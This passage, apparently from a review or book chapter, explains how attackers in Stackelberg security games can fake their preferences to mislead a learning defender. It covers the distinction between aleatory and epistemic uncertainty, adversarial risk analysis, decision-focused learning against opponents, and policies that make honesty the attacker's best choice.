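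3. His true expected gain at a target falls as its coverage rises, so he can do no better there than to face this minimum.
4. One of her maximin strategies gives every target exactly its minimum. If he leads her to that strategy, he can attack whichever target he truly likes best, and no other manipulation offers him more.

In the two-target game, v is −1/2 and each target's minimum coverage is 1/2. The attacker can therefore get at most 3/2 at A or 1/2 at B, and he gets 3/2 by pretending to gain 1.

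Theorem 3 leaves open whether other optimal manipulations could lead to a different strategy. Theorem 4 shows that if the maximin strategy covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every optimal manipulation leads to that strategy, and imitating the zero-sum type is always one of them. The defender could have computed this strategy before learning the attacker's payoffs.

Gan and colleagues consider the extra condition mild, because few targets are worthless enough to leave unguarded and guards are usually too scarce to protect any target completely. The condition is less obviously mild in a large game with few guards, where many minor targets may get no coverage. Theorem 3 still applies there, but the attacker may need a different pretence.

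Nguyen and Xu give an example with one guard and three targets. The third target matters so little to the defender that her maximin strategy, (2/3, 1/3, 0), leaves it unguarded. If the attacker were honest, she would guard each target a third of the time, he would attack the third, and both would get 1/3. By deceiving her, he gets her to leave that target unguarded, which raises his utility to 1 and lowers hers to 0. A zero-sum attacker would never choose the third target, so here he has to pretend that it is worth more to him than her loss there.

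The defender gets 0, which is better than her maximin value of −1/3, because the attacker chooses a target she hardly minds losing. His deception determines her strategy, but her utility depends on what he really wants. He would prefer to draw the guard away from the first target, where an unopposed attack would give him 2, but no payoffs he could imitate would make it sensible for her to leave that target open and still want him to attack it.

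An attacker whose true payoffs are the opposite of the defender's gains nothing by lying, because she gets her maximin value either way.

### Keeping up the pretence

The theorems assume that the attacker keeps behaving as the imitated type after the defender chooses her coverage. In the two-target game, he loses nothing by doing so once she has chosen the even split, because A is also the target he truly prefers. The same holds for the manipulation Gan and colleagues construct in their general proof.

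However, an attacker who intends to drop the pretence can gain more from a different lie. Suppose he pretends to gain 1/2 at A, so the defender guards A a third of the time and B two-thirds. If he then attacks A, his expected payoff is 2 and hers is −2/3, which is less than her maximin value. By pretending to gain almost nothing at A, he could get nearly 3 from one attack and leave her with nearly −1. The defender is therefore guaranteed at least her maximin value only if the attacker keeps acting as if his false utilities were real.

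Gan and colleagues leave such switches out of their model because they would reveal the manipulation and complicate the rest of the interaction. If the defender had cut B's coverage slightly, so that an attacker with a gain of 1/2 would strictly prefer B, a single attack on A would expose the manipulation. Exposure matters to a poacher who hopes to return every week, but not to someone planning one large attack.

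The model also leaves out what both players gain or lose while the defender is learning. Gan and colleagues expect the learning to be quick and the resulting equilibrium to last for many rounds. In the two-target game, attacking the worse target during a test lowers the attacker's payoff by at most 1, and a successful deception then gains him an extra 3/4 per attack. If he misleads the defender through ten tests, he recovers the loss within 14 further attacks. The specialist poacher needs only one hunt to recover, since he loses 0.8 by going to area 2 in the test and gains 1 more from his next hunt than he would have without the deception.

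An attacker who cares little about the future may not find manipulation worthwhile. Haghtalab and others showed in 2022 how a patient leader can learn from truthful responses when the follower is less patient, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*. The defender also needs a series of attacks to learn from. Rangers may see traces of poaching every week, but airport police hope never to observe an attack.

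### When the attacker cannot imitate every type

The defender may know enough to reject some pretences. Suppose she is sure that the gain at A is between 2 and 4. Whatever his true gain in that range, the attacker does best by pretending that it is 2, the lowest value she will believe. She then guards A two-thirds of the time and gets −1/3. She could have chosen this robust coverage from the range alone, so learning from his behaviour again adds nothing. The range still helps her, because he cannot manipulate it and it keeps her payoff above −1/2.

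Limiting how far an attacker can misstate his gain works similarly. If his true gain is 3 and he can misstate it by at most 0.5, he pretends it is 2.5, and the defender loses only 0.036, compared with 0.25 when there is no limit.

Nguyen and Xu study limits of this kind in larger games. They restrict either the range of each false payoff or the number of targets about which the attacker can lie. If the zero-sum type is within the limits, the attacker still does best by imitating it. Otherwise the best lie depends on the game. To find it, they compute for each target the permitted payoffs that would minimise the defender's coverage of that target while still making the defender expect the attack there. The attacker then picks the target that offers him the most under his true payoffs.

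In tests on random games with rewards of 1 to 10 and penalties of the same size, the attacker could lie about payoffs within intervals of width 1 or 2. On average, even these limited lies made the attacker better off and the defender worse off. The effect grew with the width of the interval and the share of targets the attacker could lie about, although each further target added less. Computing the best lie took about 455 seconds with 160 targets, so a capable attacker could do it.

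Gan and colleagues found a sharper contrast in random games where the attacker could imitate any type on a finite list, typically of 100. A defender who ignored manipulation lost very little when all the types were random, but a great deal when the list always included the zero-sum type. The attacker probably benefits less from having many alternatives than from having one that suits his purpose. Nguyen and Xu's attacker could adjust his false payoffs to the game, while imitating a randomly drawn type is unlikely to make the defender place the guard where the attacker wants it.

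It therefore helps to know which types the defender could rule out. The zero-sum type would often be the hardest to rule out, because in a security problem she would expect an attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible.

### Outside security games

In a security game, the attacker always wants less protection at the target he attacks, and the defender always wants more. In other Stackelberg games, the leader and follower often have some interests in common. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) covers all Stackelberg games with finitely many actions. It proves that, by deceiving the leader, a follower can bring about a combination of her strategy and his response if and only if it gives her at least her maximin value.

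The second part holds because she would switch to her maximin strategy if the alternative were worse. For the first part, the follower could cooperate only if she plays the strategy he wants, and answer any other strategy in the way that hurts her most. She could then get no more than her maximin value by playing anything else. But there may be no payoffs that make all these threats best responses, and a leader who noticed this would know that he was bluffing. Most of the proof shows that suitable false payoffs always exist. A computer can find them in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

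In one of the paper's examples, a leader and a follower in effect divide a dollar. The leader demands a share, and the follower either accepts the rest or takes an outside option worth 10 cents, which leaves the leader with nothing. If the leader knows what the outside option is worth, she demands 90 cents and the follower accepts 10. If he behaves as if it were worth the whole dollar, she demands nothing in the equilibrium he hopes for.

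However, every demand then gives her zero, so she has no reason to choose the one he wants. If he instead pretends that the option is worth 99 cents, her only optimal demand is 1 cent. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always come as close as he likes to his best outcome by reporting false payoffs that leave the leader a single equilibrium.

In the dollar game, the leader ends up at or near her maximin value of zero, but in other games she may do better. Nguyen and Xu illustrate this with a couple choosing between the opera and a basketball game. If they both go to the opera, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If they both go to basketball, she gets 1 and he gets 2. Both get nothing if they go separately. With an honest follower, the leader commits to the opera and gets 2. The follower's best lie is to act as if he will go to basketball whatever she does. She then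 commits to basketball and gets 1, which is still more than her maximin value of 2/3. He gets 2, whereas posing as a zero-sum opponent would give him 4/3.

A follower's deception can even help the leader. Gan, Xu and colleagues use a version of the *prisoner's dilemma* in which the leader moves first. Both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower defects whatever the leader does, so the leader defects too, and both get −2. If the follower convinces the leader that he values mutual cooperation at 1, she cooperates because she expects him to do the same. He then cooperates to maintain the deception, and both get −1.

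The formula for decision loss gives the leader's choice a loss of 1, because the follower would defect if he acted on his true payoffs, leaving her with −3 instead of −2. In fact she gains 1, because he keeps acting according to his false type. The formula can give the wrong answer when the follower's behaviour depends on what he wants the leader to believe.

### Learning which lie to tell

So far, the follower has known the leader's payoffs, while she has had to learn his. Chen, Deng and colleagues find that even a follower who starts out knowing only his own payoffs can learn his best manipulation in polynomial time. He does this by trying out false payoffs and observing how the leader commits in response.

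In the two-target game, an attacker who doesn't know how much the defender minds losing each target could use her own search method to find his best lie. He pretends to have some gain at A, lets her settle on a coverage, and looks for the target where she has cut protection slightly to attract his attack. That target is A if he pretends to gain 2, and B if he pretends to gain 1/2. By repeatedly halving the range in between, he finds that the switch comes at 1, which is his best lie. If she minded losing A twice as much as B, the switch and his best lie would both be at 2.

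With the general method, too, the follower doesn't need to learn the leader's exact payoffs. For each of his own responses, he learns which changes in her strategy would make her better off. He also finds a strategy that gives her exactly her maximin value. With this information, he can test which outcomes he can bring about, and he chooses the one he likes best.

All of this works only if the leader doesn't notice what the follower is doing and responds to each set of false payoffs as if she were meeting a new follower. Chen and colleagues think this is realistic on online platforms, where one person can easily open many accounts and see what prices or recommendations each receives. A poacher would find it much harder to pass for many different poachers in a row, and the ranger would have to repeat her learning process for each attempt.

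The follower must also be able to ask whether a particular outcome is an equilibrium under the payoffs he reports. The method may not work if several outcomes qualify and he sees only the one the leader chooses, a case Chen and colleagues leave open.

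## Whether the three sources differ in kind

A noisy scale, a model of the wrong form and a poacher who fakes his preferences can all leave a decision maker with the same wrong parameter value. Two common claims bear on whether she needs to know which of them caused the error. The first is that noise and ignorance are distinct kinds of uncertainty. The second is that an attacker's choice is just another uncertain quantity, so she can assign it a probability as she would tomorrow's demand. Each claim rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

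The first claim has a long history. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in Pascal's work. With Fermat, he calculated how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome could differ each time people played. Soon afterwards he treated belief in God as a wager on a statement that is either true or false, so the gambler is uncertain only because he lacks knowledge.

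### A coin toss under different models

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on engineering risk, that the boundary between noise and ignorance depends on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Two modellers could therefore disagree about how to classify the same uncertainty, such as the outcome of a coin toss.

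| How she models the toss | Aleatory part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | the result | none |
| The coin has an unknown bias | the result, given the bias | the bias |
| The coin obeys the laws of motion | tiny disturbances, such as air currents | the speed and spin of the throw |
| The coin has landed under her hand | none | the result |

The coin is the same in the first three rows, and only the model changes. The florist moved the line in the same way when she began to account for the weather, which cut the standard deviation of demand from 20 bouquets to 16.

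A defender of the distinction can reply that some randomness is irreducible under any model. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, no measurement would let anyone predict when a particular atom will decay. Demand and travel times are rarely random in that sense. Badings and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but they mean that nobody could realistically gather the missing knowledge, and they concede that what counts as realistic may be a philosophical question.

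Even when engineers agree to treat something as random, they still have to estimate how random it is. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain and improves with more data. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities seem to be textbook examples with dice and coins that are assumed to be fair.

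Recent critics doubt that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" refer to definite quantities. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely. On one definition, epistemic uncertainty is the extent to which the plausible models disagree. It is then as high as possible, because one model predicts heads for certain and the other predicts tails. On another definition, it depends on how many models are still plausible, so it is close to zero, because only two of all the possible biases remain. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) uses a case like this to show that the definitions conflict. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the incoherence they find in the literature to researchers using two words for more than two quantities.

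These critics give good reasons to specify exactly which quantity one is measuring, but they don't settle the practical question of what more information would achieve. Whichever definition one prefers, looking at both sides of a coin with identical faces shows how every future toss will land, while inspecting a fair coin does not.

### Ignorance that many components share

According to PNNL, a US national laboratory, analysts sometimes say that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't affect what the decision maker learns from a study. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen identify a case where the label does affect this. Ignorance about something that many components have in common makes their failures dependent, and an analyst who treats it as separate noise in each component will miss that dependence.

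Suppose a factory buys 100 identical pumps and keeps 15 spares. Each pump has a 10% chance of failing within a year. In one case, the factory knows this rate from long experience, and the pumps fail independently. In the other, all the pumps come from one new batch, which the factory considers equally likely to have a failure rate of 2% or 18%.

| | Known rate of 10% | Batch with a rate of 2% or 18% |
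|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given pump fails | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of failures in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3 | 8.5 |
| Chance that 100 pumps need more than 15 spares | 4% | 37% |
| Chance that 10,000 pumps need more than 1,500 spares | almost zero | 50% |

A study of single pumps would show no difference between the two columns. The correlation between any two pumps in the batch is only 0.07, yet the risk of running out of spares is nine times as high as with independent failures. Buying more pumps and spares in the same proportion practically eliminates the risk when failures are independent, because the noise averages out, but with the batch it raises the risk to 50%, the chance that the batch is bad.

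The remedies differ too. If the factory first runs 20 pumps from the batch for a year and none fails, the probability that the batch is bad drops from 50% to about 3%. If the factory already knows the failure rate, it learns nothing from the same test. Buying from several manufacturers would also reduce the risk from a bad batch, provided their faults are unrelated.

So the label depends on the model, but the factory can still use it to judge whether a test could help and whether the errors might all be in the same direction. The factory can use this information without any special mathematics, by replacing the separate probability distributions for each pump with one for all the pumps together.

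### Whether one distribution is enough

A stronger version of the claim is that noise and ignorance need different mathematics. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging consensus among engineers that ordinary probability suits noise, while ignorance may need another method that does not confuse it with variability. Bayesians disagree. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* summarises their view that a single probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its origin. In the pump example, the 50% for a bad batch is a degree of belief and the 18% is a frequency, but the factory multiplies them like any other probabilities.

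The best-known challenge to this view comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. It describes an urn that contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
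| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins either way in the second pair, so that preference implies the opposite.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gave a rule that allows both. As in distributionally robust optimisation, the decision maker has a set of distributions and picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. If her set contains every possible mixture of black and yellow, she values the four bets at $33, $0, $67 and $33, which produces Ellsberg's pattern. A smaller set also produces it, such as one where the chance of black ranges from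 1/4 to 5/12.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed which assumptions about preferences lead to this rule. These assumptions depart from Bayesian theory mainly by allowing hedging to have a value of its own. Half a bet on black and half a bet on yellow together pay $50 unless the ball is red. They pay about $33 on average whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, while the worst-case value of either bet alone is zero.

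Howard Raiffa used a similar hedge in 1961 to defend the Bayesian side. Someone who can choose her colour can toss a fair coin and bet on black for heads and yellow for tails. She then wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. The hedge doesn't help someone who can bet only on black. A Bayesian would tell her to assign black a probability, normally 1/3 by symmetry, and stick to it.

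Bayesians also point out that the worst-case rule can lead to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a woman who follows the rule holds a ticket for "red or yellow". She pays $10 to exchange it for "black or yellow", because that raises her worst-case value from $33 to $67. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the lowest chance of red is 1/3 and the lowest chance of black is zero, so she pays another $10 to get her old ticket back. She has spent $20 and holds the ticket she started with. She could avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start and keeping to it, but then she would have to go against the rule once she hears the news.

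Distrust of whoever filled the urn can justify both preferences in Ellsberg's pattern only if the contents depend on her bet, as they would if an opponent filled the urn after she had chosen. He would leave out black balls when she bets on black, and yellow ones when she bets on "red or yellow". If the contents are fixed and she suspects that there are few black balls, she should expect many yellow ones and prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The worst-case rule values each bet at exactly what she would get against such an opponent, which is accurate if he exists but cautious if she merely doesn't know what is in the urn.

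The choice between a distribution and a set also depends on what the decision maker wants. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that a set can be enough even when she knows all the probabilities. Suppose the florist knows the distribution of demand at her first shop and wants the highest profit she can count on nine days out of ten. Demand is at least 74 on about 90% of days. If she plans for the worst case in that set, she orders 74 bouquets, which is also the best order for her goal. With bouquets at $1, she makes $666 on each of those days. A set is therefore enough here, although her uncertainty is pure noise. Probability can also be used for ignorance, since Simeone recommends Bayesian averaging as one of the standard methods when a model's parameters are unknown.

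### A fixed probability for an attacker

Nobody disputes that the defender doesn't know what an attacker will do, and the claim that he is one more uncertain quantity starts from that fact. The problem is the probability she assigns to his actions.

Suppose the defender with one guard and two targets finds that 90% of past attacks were on A. If she treats this figure like the chance of rain, her best plan is to guard A all the time, and she expects to lose only 0.1. The attacker sees this and attacks B, so she loses 1. She would have lost 1/4 if she had guarded A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The 90% may have been an accurate summary of past attacks, but it applied only to the coverage she had then.

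This problem led to a public dispute in the United States over the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment used *probabilistic risk analysis*, a method engineers had developed for accidents in complex systems such as nuclear power stations. An event tree divided an attack into successive steps, and the analysts assigned probabilities to the branches, including those for the terrorists' decisions. The US National Research Council's 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, criticised the use of fixed probabilities for those decisions and recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own goals.

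In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended a role for the method. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough for such a new problem, and that probabilities can express an analyst's beliefs about an intelligent opponent as well as about a machine. Analysts can ask experts for different probabilities under different defences, or take the probabilities from a model of the attacker's decision.

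The defender can answer the objection about the guard by assigning a separate attack probability to each coverage. If she sets the probability of an attack on A at 100% up to a coverage of 3/4 and at 0% above it, she finds the right plan. But she then needs a probability for every defence she might choose, including many she has never tried, and past attacks are little help in estimating those.

Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers do research before they act, so they may know things the defender's experts don't. The defender's probabilities can then be a poor guide even if the experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated.

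Suppose one in ten facilities has a hidden flaw that would let an attack succeed, and experts correctly give each facility a 10% chance of being vulnerable. An attacker who picks a facility at random succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can inspect ten facilities before choosing finds at least one flaw 65% of the time, and if he calls off the attack whenever he finds none, every attack he makes succeeds. A storm is no more likely to hit a flawed facility than a sound one, so 10% would have been the right figure for storms.

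A Bayesian can handle this too, by estimating how likely a flaw is given that the attacker has chosen to attack, but she needs a model of what the attacker knows and how he uses it. Brown and Cox instead recommend that defenders choose plans that perform well under the various probabilities an attacker might act on.

### Deriving the attack from the attacker's reasoning

*Adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua and others introduced in 2009, builds such a model. Standard game theory usually assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, or at least that both know the same probability distribution over them. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) objects that this is unrealistic in security, where opponents hide information and spread falsehoods. Its method analyses the problem only from the defender's side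 and works as follows.

1. The defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker's utilities and beliefs, including his beliefs about what she will do, with probability distributions.
2. She draws one set of utilities and beliefs at random and works out which attack would be best for him.
3. She repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability.
4. She chooses the defence with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.

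The simulation can be slow because each draw requires solving the attacker's problem. To speed it up, Camacho and colleagues draw defences, attacks and outcomes together from an artificial distribution in which each defence appears in proportion to its expected utility. The defence that appears most often is then the best one.

In the two-target game, suppose the attacker can no longer observe the coverage and has to guess it. The defender thinks the attacker's gain at A is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and that his guess of how often she guards A is uniformly distributed between 50% and 100%. He attacks A if his guess is below 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5 respectively. The probability that he attacks A is therefore 1/3, 1/2 or 3/5, which averages about 48%. She should therefore keep the guard at B all the time, which gives her −0.478 on average, slightly better than the −0.5 from an even split.

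If the attacker follows the same reasoning, he attacks A and the defender gets −1. She could allow for this, but the attacker might then anticipate her adjustment, and so on. Camacho and colleagues stop at a "level-2" defender, who assumes that the attacker maximises his expected utility without expecting her to think strategically. They note that the method extends to higher levels.

Banks, Rios and Ríos Insua (2015), in the book *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, call uncertainty about how an opponent reasons *concept uncertainty*. They distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty about outcomes and epistemic uncertainty about the opponent's payoffs and beliefs. In the example, a small amount of concept uncertainty changes the defender's best strategy. If she thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker will work out her coverage, she should stop leaving A open and guard it two-thirds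 of the time. She then gets −1/3 if he does work it out and about −0.51 if he doesn't.

Concept uncertainty looks epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, since an informer could tell the defender how the attacker thinks. But what she learns may not stay true, because the attacker may start to reason differently once he realises how she reasons, whereas a pump from a bad batch doesn't become more reliable when the factory buys extra spares. She may also have learned his payoffs from behaviour that he faked, and the method allows for this only if she includes deception among the things he might be doing.

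### Predictions that an opponent can exploit

Two papers from 2026 test what happens when a decision maker learns a parameter from data and then faces an opponent. Both build on decision-focused learning (surveyed by Mandi and colleagues), which trains models for decision quality.

In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a ranger predicts how many elephants are in each cell of a grid and plans her patrols. The poachers know her plan and where the elephants really are. If they go to a cell of value v that she patrols with probability α, she gets v(2α − 1) and they get the negative of that. In one example with nine cells, the central cell is worth 3, six others are worth 1 and two are worth nothing. The same formula gives the last row of the table.

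| Prediction | Total error | Patrol of the central cell | Poachers' target | Ranger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell is worth 1 | 4 | 1/9 | the central cell | −2.33 |
| The centre is worth 9, the rest nothing | 12 | more than 1/2 | a cell worth 1 | −1 at worst |
| Correct values | 0 | 7/19 | any cell of value | −0.79 |

The prediction with three times the error gives the better result because it draws the patrol towards the cell that matters most. This mismatch between accuracy and payoff can also occur when one person decides alone. In the two-item example from Mandi and colleagues, the least accurate estimate led to the right choice with no opponent involved. Handina and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the mismatch has no analogue in decisions made by one person.

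Their second result, that a wrong prediction can beat the correct one, does depend on having an opponent. In their example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. At the equilibrium for the true state, both choose 1/2 and the first player gets 0.50. If she wrongly believes that numbers below 3/4 would be disastrous for her, she chooses 3/4, the other player responds with 5/8, and she gets 0.62. Her mistake helps because it commits her to a higher number, which he sees and reacts to. If she had understood that he would react, she could have chosen 1 and got 0.72 with the correct prediction. A Stackelberg leader already takes the response into account, so a wrong prediction can never improve her result if the follower breaks ties in her favour.

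Handina and colleagues also ran simulations with real data, using GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park in Namibia and passenger numbers from 123 subway stations in Manhattan. The standard method trained a neural network for accuracy and then computed the best patrol for its predictions. Their best method alternated between training for accuracy and training directly on the defender's payoff against an attacker who responds. After each stage, it kept the new network only if the payoff improved on held-out data.

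| Method | Elephants: average error | Elephants: defender's payoff | Subway: average error | Subway: defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 0.110 | −0.831 | 0.409 | −13.61 |
| Alternating | 0.458 | −0.173 | 0.736 | −12.58 |

In the elephant game, the alternating method had four times the prediction error but cut the loss by almost 80%. In the subway game it cut the loss by only 8%, and no method was best every day. The attackers were simulated and always knew the true values. Both methods accounted for the attacker when computing the patrol and differed only in training, so the results show how much ignoring the attacker during training increases the loss. The researchers did not test a method that trains on decision quality without an opponent, which would have shown how much of the gain came from modelling the attacker's response.

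Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) made that comparison in *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, with the learner as the follower. A smuggler predicts the cost of each link in a road network. The police, who know both the true costs and his predictions, add delays to a few links. He sees the delays and takes the route with the lowest predicted cost.

Ordinary decision-focused training can fail here even after it has reached zero loss. Suppose there are two routes, and the second is actually faster by 4. A model that predicts a difference of 2.4 still picks the right route, so training doesn't correct the estimate. If the police then add a delay of 3 to the second route, it is still faster by 1, but the model now picks the first. The smuggler therefore needs to predict the size of the difference, not just which route is faster. Random roadworks could cause the same mistake,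 but they would fall where his predictions are wrong only by chance, whereas the police can choose those places deliberately.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh's remedy is to add delays to the training examples, either at random, which amounts to treating the police as noise, or where they would add most to a fully informed smuggler's costs. They measured how much more each method's routes cost than the best available ones, as a percentage of the best cost. On a small grid with 40 links and five delays, with costs too complex for the model to learn exactly, ordinary decision-focused training did about 13 percentage points worse than training for accuracy. Training with random delays did about 3 points better than training for accuracy, and training with worst-case delays about 6 points better.

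The results were mixed on the road network of Anaheim, California, where the police could still delay only five of the 914 links. In the simpler of two settings, training for accuracy beat every decision-focused method once the police intervened. In the more complex one, ordinary decision-focused training, which ignores the police, still did about 100 points better than training for accuracy. Training with worst-case delays did a further 50 points better, and 40 points better than training with random delays. Hartmann and Naghizadeh attribute this last gap, which was larger than on the grid, to the size of the network, since five random delays among 914 links seldom fall on the ones the police would choose. On the grid, where random delays often covered the important links, treating the opponent as noise worked nearly as well. The costs on both networks were synthetic, and each comparison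 rests on five simulations.

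## Decision rules that withstand manipulation

The attacker who fakes a low gain at A benefits only because the defender moves her guard in response. If she ignored his behaviour and always split the guard evenly, he would have no reason to pretend, but she would get −1/2 even against an honest attacker. She can do better by changing the rule she uses to set coverage from his behaviour, because that rule determines how much he gains from each pretence.

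Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a small adjustment. When the defender learns that (1/2, 1/2) is the best coverage, she plays (1/2, 49/100) instead. An attacker who really gained 1 at each target would now strictly prefer B, so a manipulator pretending to be that attacker has to attack B too. He gets only 0.51 there, less than the 3/4 he would get if she knew his real gain and played (3/4, 1/4).

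But she can't take one percentage point off B every time. The table shows what happens if she does and the attacker's real gain at A is 3.

| Gain he shows at A | Coverage she learns | Coverage she plays | Target attacked | Attacker's true expected gain | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.49 | B | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| 3 (true) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.24 | B | 0.76 | −0.76 |
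| 99 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0 | B | 1 | −1 |

An honest attacker now prefers B, so she gets −0.76 from him instead of −0.25. A dishonest one does even better by exaggerating his gain at A, which draws the guard away from B. The cut does remove the attacker's incentive to lead her to her maximin strategy, which is all that Gan and colleagues claim. She can withstand every pretence only by choosing her responses to all of them together.

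### Committing to a policy

Gan and colleagues call such a set of responses a *policy*. For every type the attacker might imitate, the policy specifies the coverage the defender will play and the target an attacker of that type will choose. The defender commits to the policy first. The attacker knows it, or learns it from experience, and imitates whichever type earns him the most.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker's gain at A is either 1 or 3. If he acts as if it were 3, she puts 3/4 of the guard on A and 1/4 on B, then reduces the guard on A very slightly so that he attacks there. If he acts as if it were 1, she splits the guard evenly, then reduces the guard on B very slightly so that he has to attack B. An attacker whose real gain is 3 gets about 3/4 if he is honest and about 1/2 if he lies. One whose real gain is 1 gets about 1/2 if he is honest and 1/4 if he lies. Neither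 has a reason to lie, and protecting against manipulation in this way barely lowers the defender's payoff.

A third possible gain, 2, makes this harder. She would normally respond to that type with (2/3, 1/3) and expect an attack on A. An attacker with a real gain of 3 would then pretend to gain 2, because he would get 1 instead of 3/4. She could cut the guard's time at B to send him there, but B has only a third of that time, so she would lose 2/3 instead of 1/3 to an honest attacker with a gain of 2. She does better to play (2/3, 1/3) for both types.

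| Gain he shows at A | Coverage under the policy | Target attacked | Defender's utility | Her utility if every attacker were honest by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, just under 1/2 | B | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | A | −1/3 | −1/4 |

The policy again makes honesty the best choice for all three types, by giving up some of the benefit of knowing that the gain is 3. If an attacker with that gain would have been honest anyway, she loses 1/12 by using the policy. If he would have manipulated her, she is 1/6 better off, since the plug-in decision would have left her with −1/2. When the gain is 3, the policy is worth using if the probability of manipulation is above one in three. For the other two gains, she loses practically nothing by using it.

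### Measuring and computing the best policy

Ranking policies by the defender's worst utility over all possible attackers does not separate good policies from careless ones, even though it is the obvious method. Against an attacker whose payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's, no policy gives her more than her maximin value. The plug-in decision already guarantees that value, so no other policy can rank above it.

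Gan and colleagues instead divide what she gets from each type by what she would have got from an honest attacker of that type, after adding a constant to all payoffs so that none is negative. The lowest of these ratios is the *efficiency of the policy*. With 1 added to the payoffs in the two-target game, the policy in the last table has an efficiency of 8/9, because its lowest ratio is 2/3 divided by 3/4. The plug-in decision has an efficiency of 2/3, because an attacker with a gain of 3 cuts her utility from 3/4 to 1/2.

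The ratio is useful for comparing policies within one game, but its size depends on the constant. If she added 10 instead of 1, the plug-in decision would have an efficiency of 0.97, although her loss from the manipulation would be the same.

When the list of possible types is finite, an algorithm can find the most efficient policy.

1. For each type, calculate the defender's utility against an honest attacker, and sort the types from the highest of these utilities to the lowest.
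2. Choose an efficiency to aim for.
3. Take the types in order. For each one, find the lowest coverage of every target that gives her the chosen share of her honest utility and leaves no earlier type better off imitating this one. Never use more coverage than the plug-in decision would.
4. If the resulting policy reaches the chosen efficiency, aim higher, and otherwise aim lower, halving the range each time.

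For security games, the algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types, and its policy always makes honesty the attacker's best choice. Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Security games are easier because more coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker there.

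They tested the policies on the random games mentioned earlier, which typically had 50 targets and 10 guards. When the attacker could imitate the zero-sum type, the best policy was far more efficient than the plug-in decision and sometimes recovered nearly all of the defender's honest utility. Without that type, there was little loss to recover. The simulated attackers always knew the defender's policy and found the best lie, so these results show how much commitment helps against a very capable manipulator.

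The algorithm requires a list of possible types, which the defender may not have. For that case, Gan and colleagues borrow from *quantal response*, a model of imperfectly rational people who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best. After learning a type, the defender plays the plug-in coverage but randomly picks one of the attacker's tied targets to make slightly more attractive. She picks target i with probability proportional to exp(φuᵢ), where uᵢ is her utility from an attack there and φ controls how strongly she favours better outcomes.

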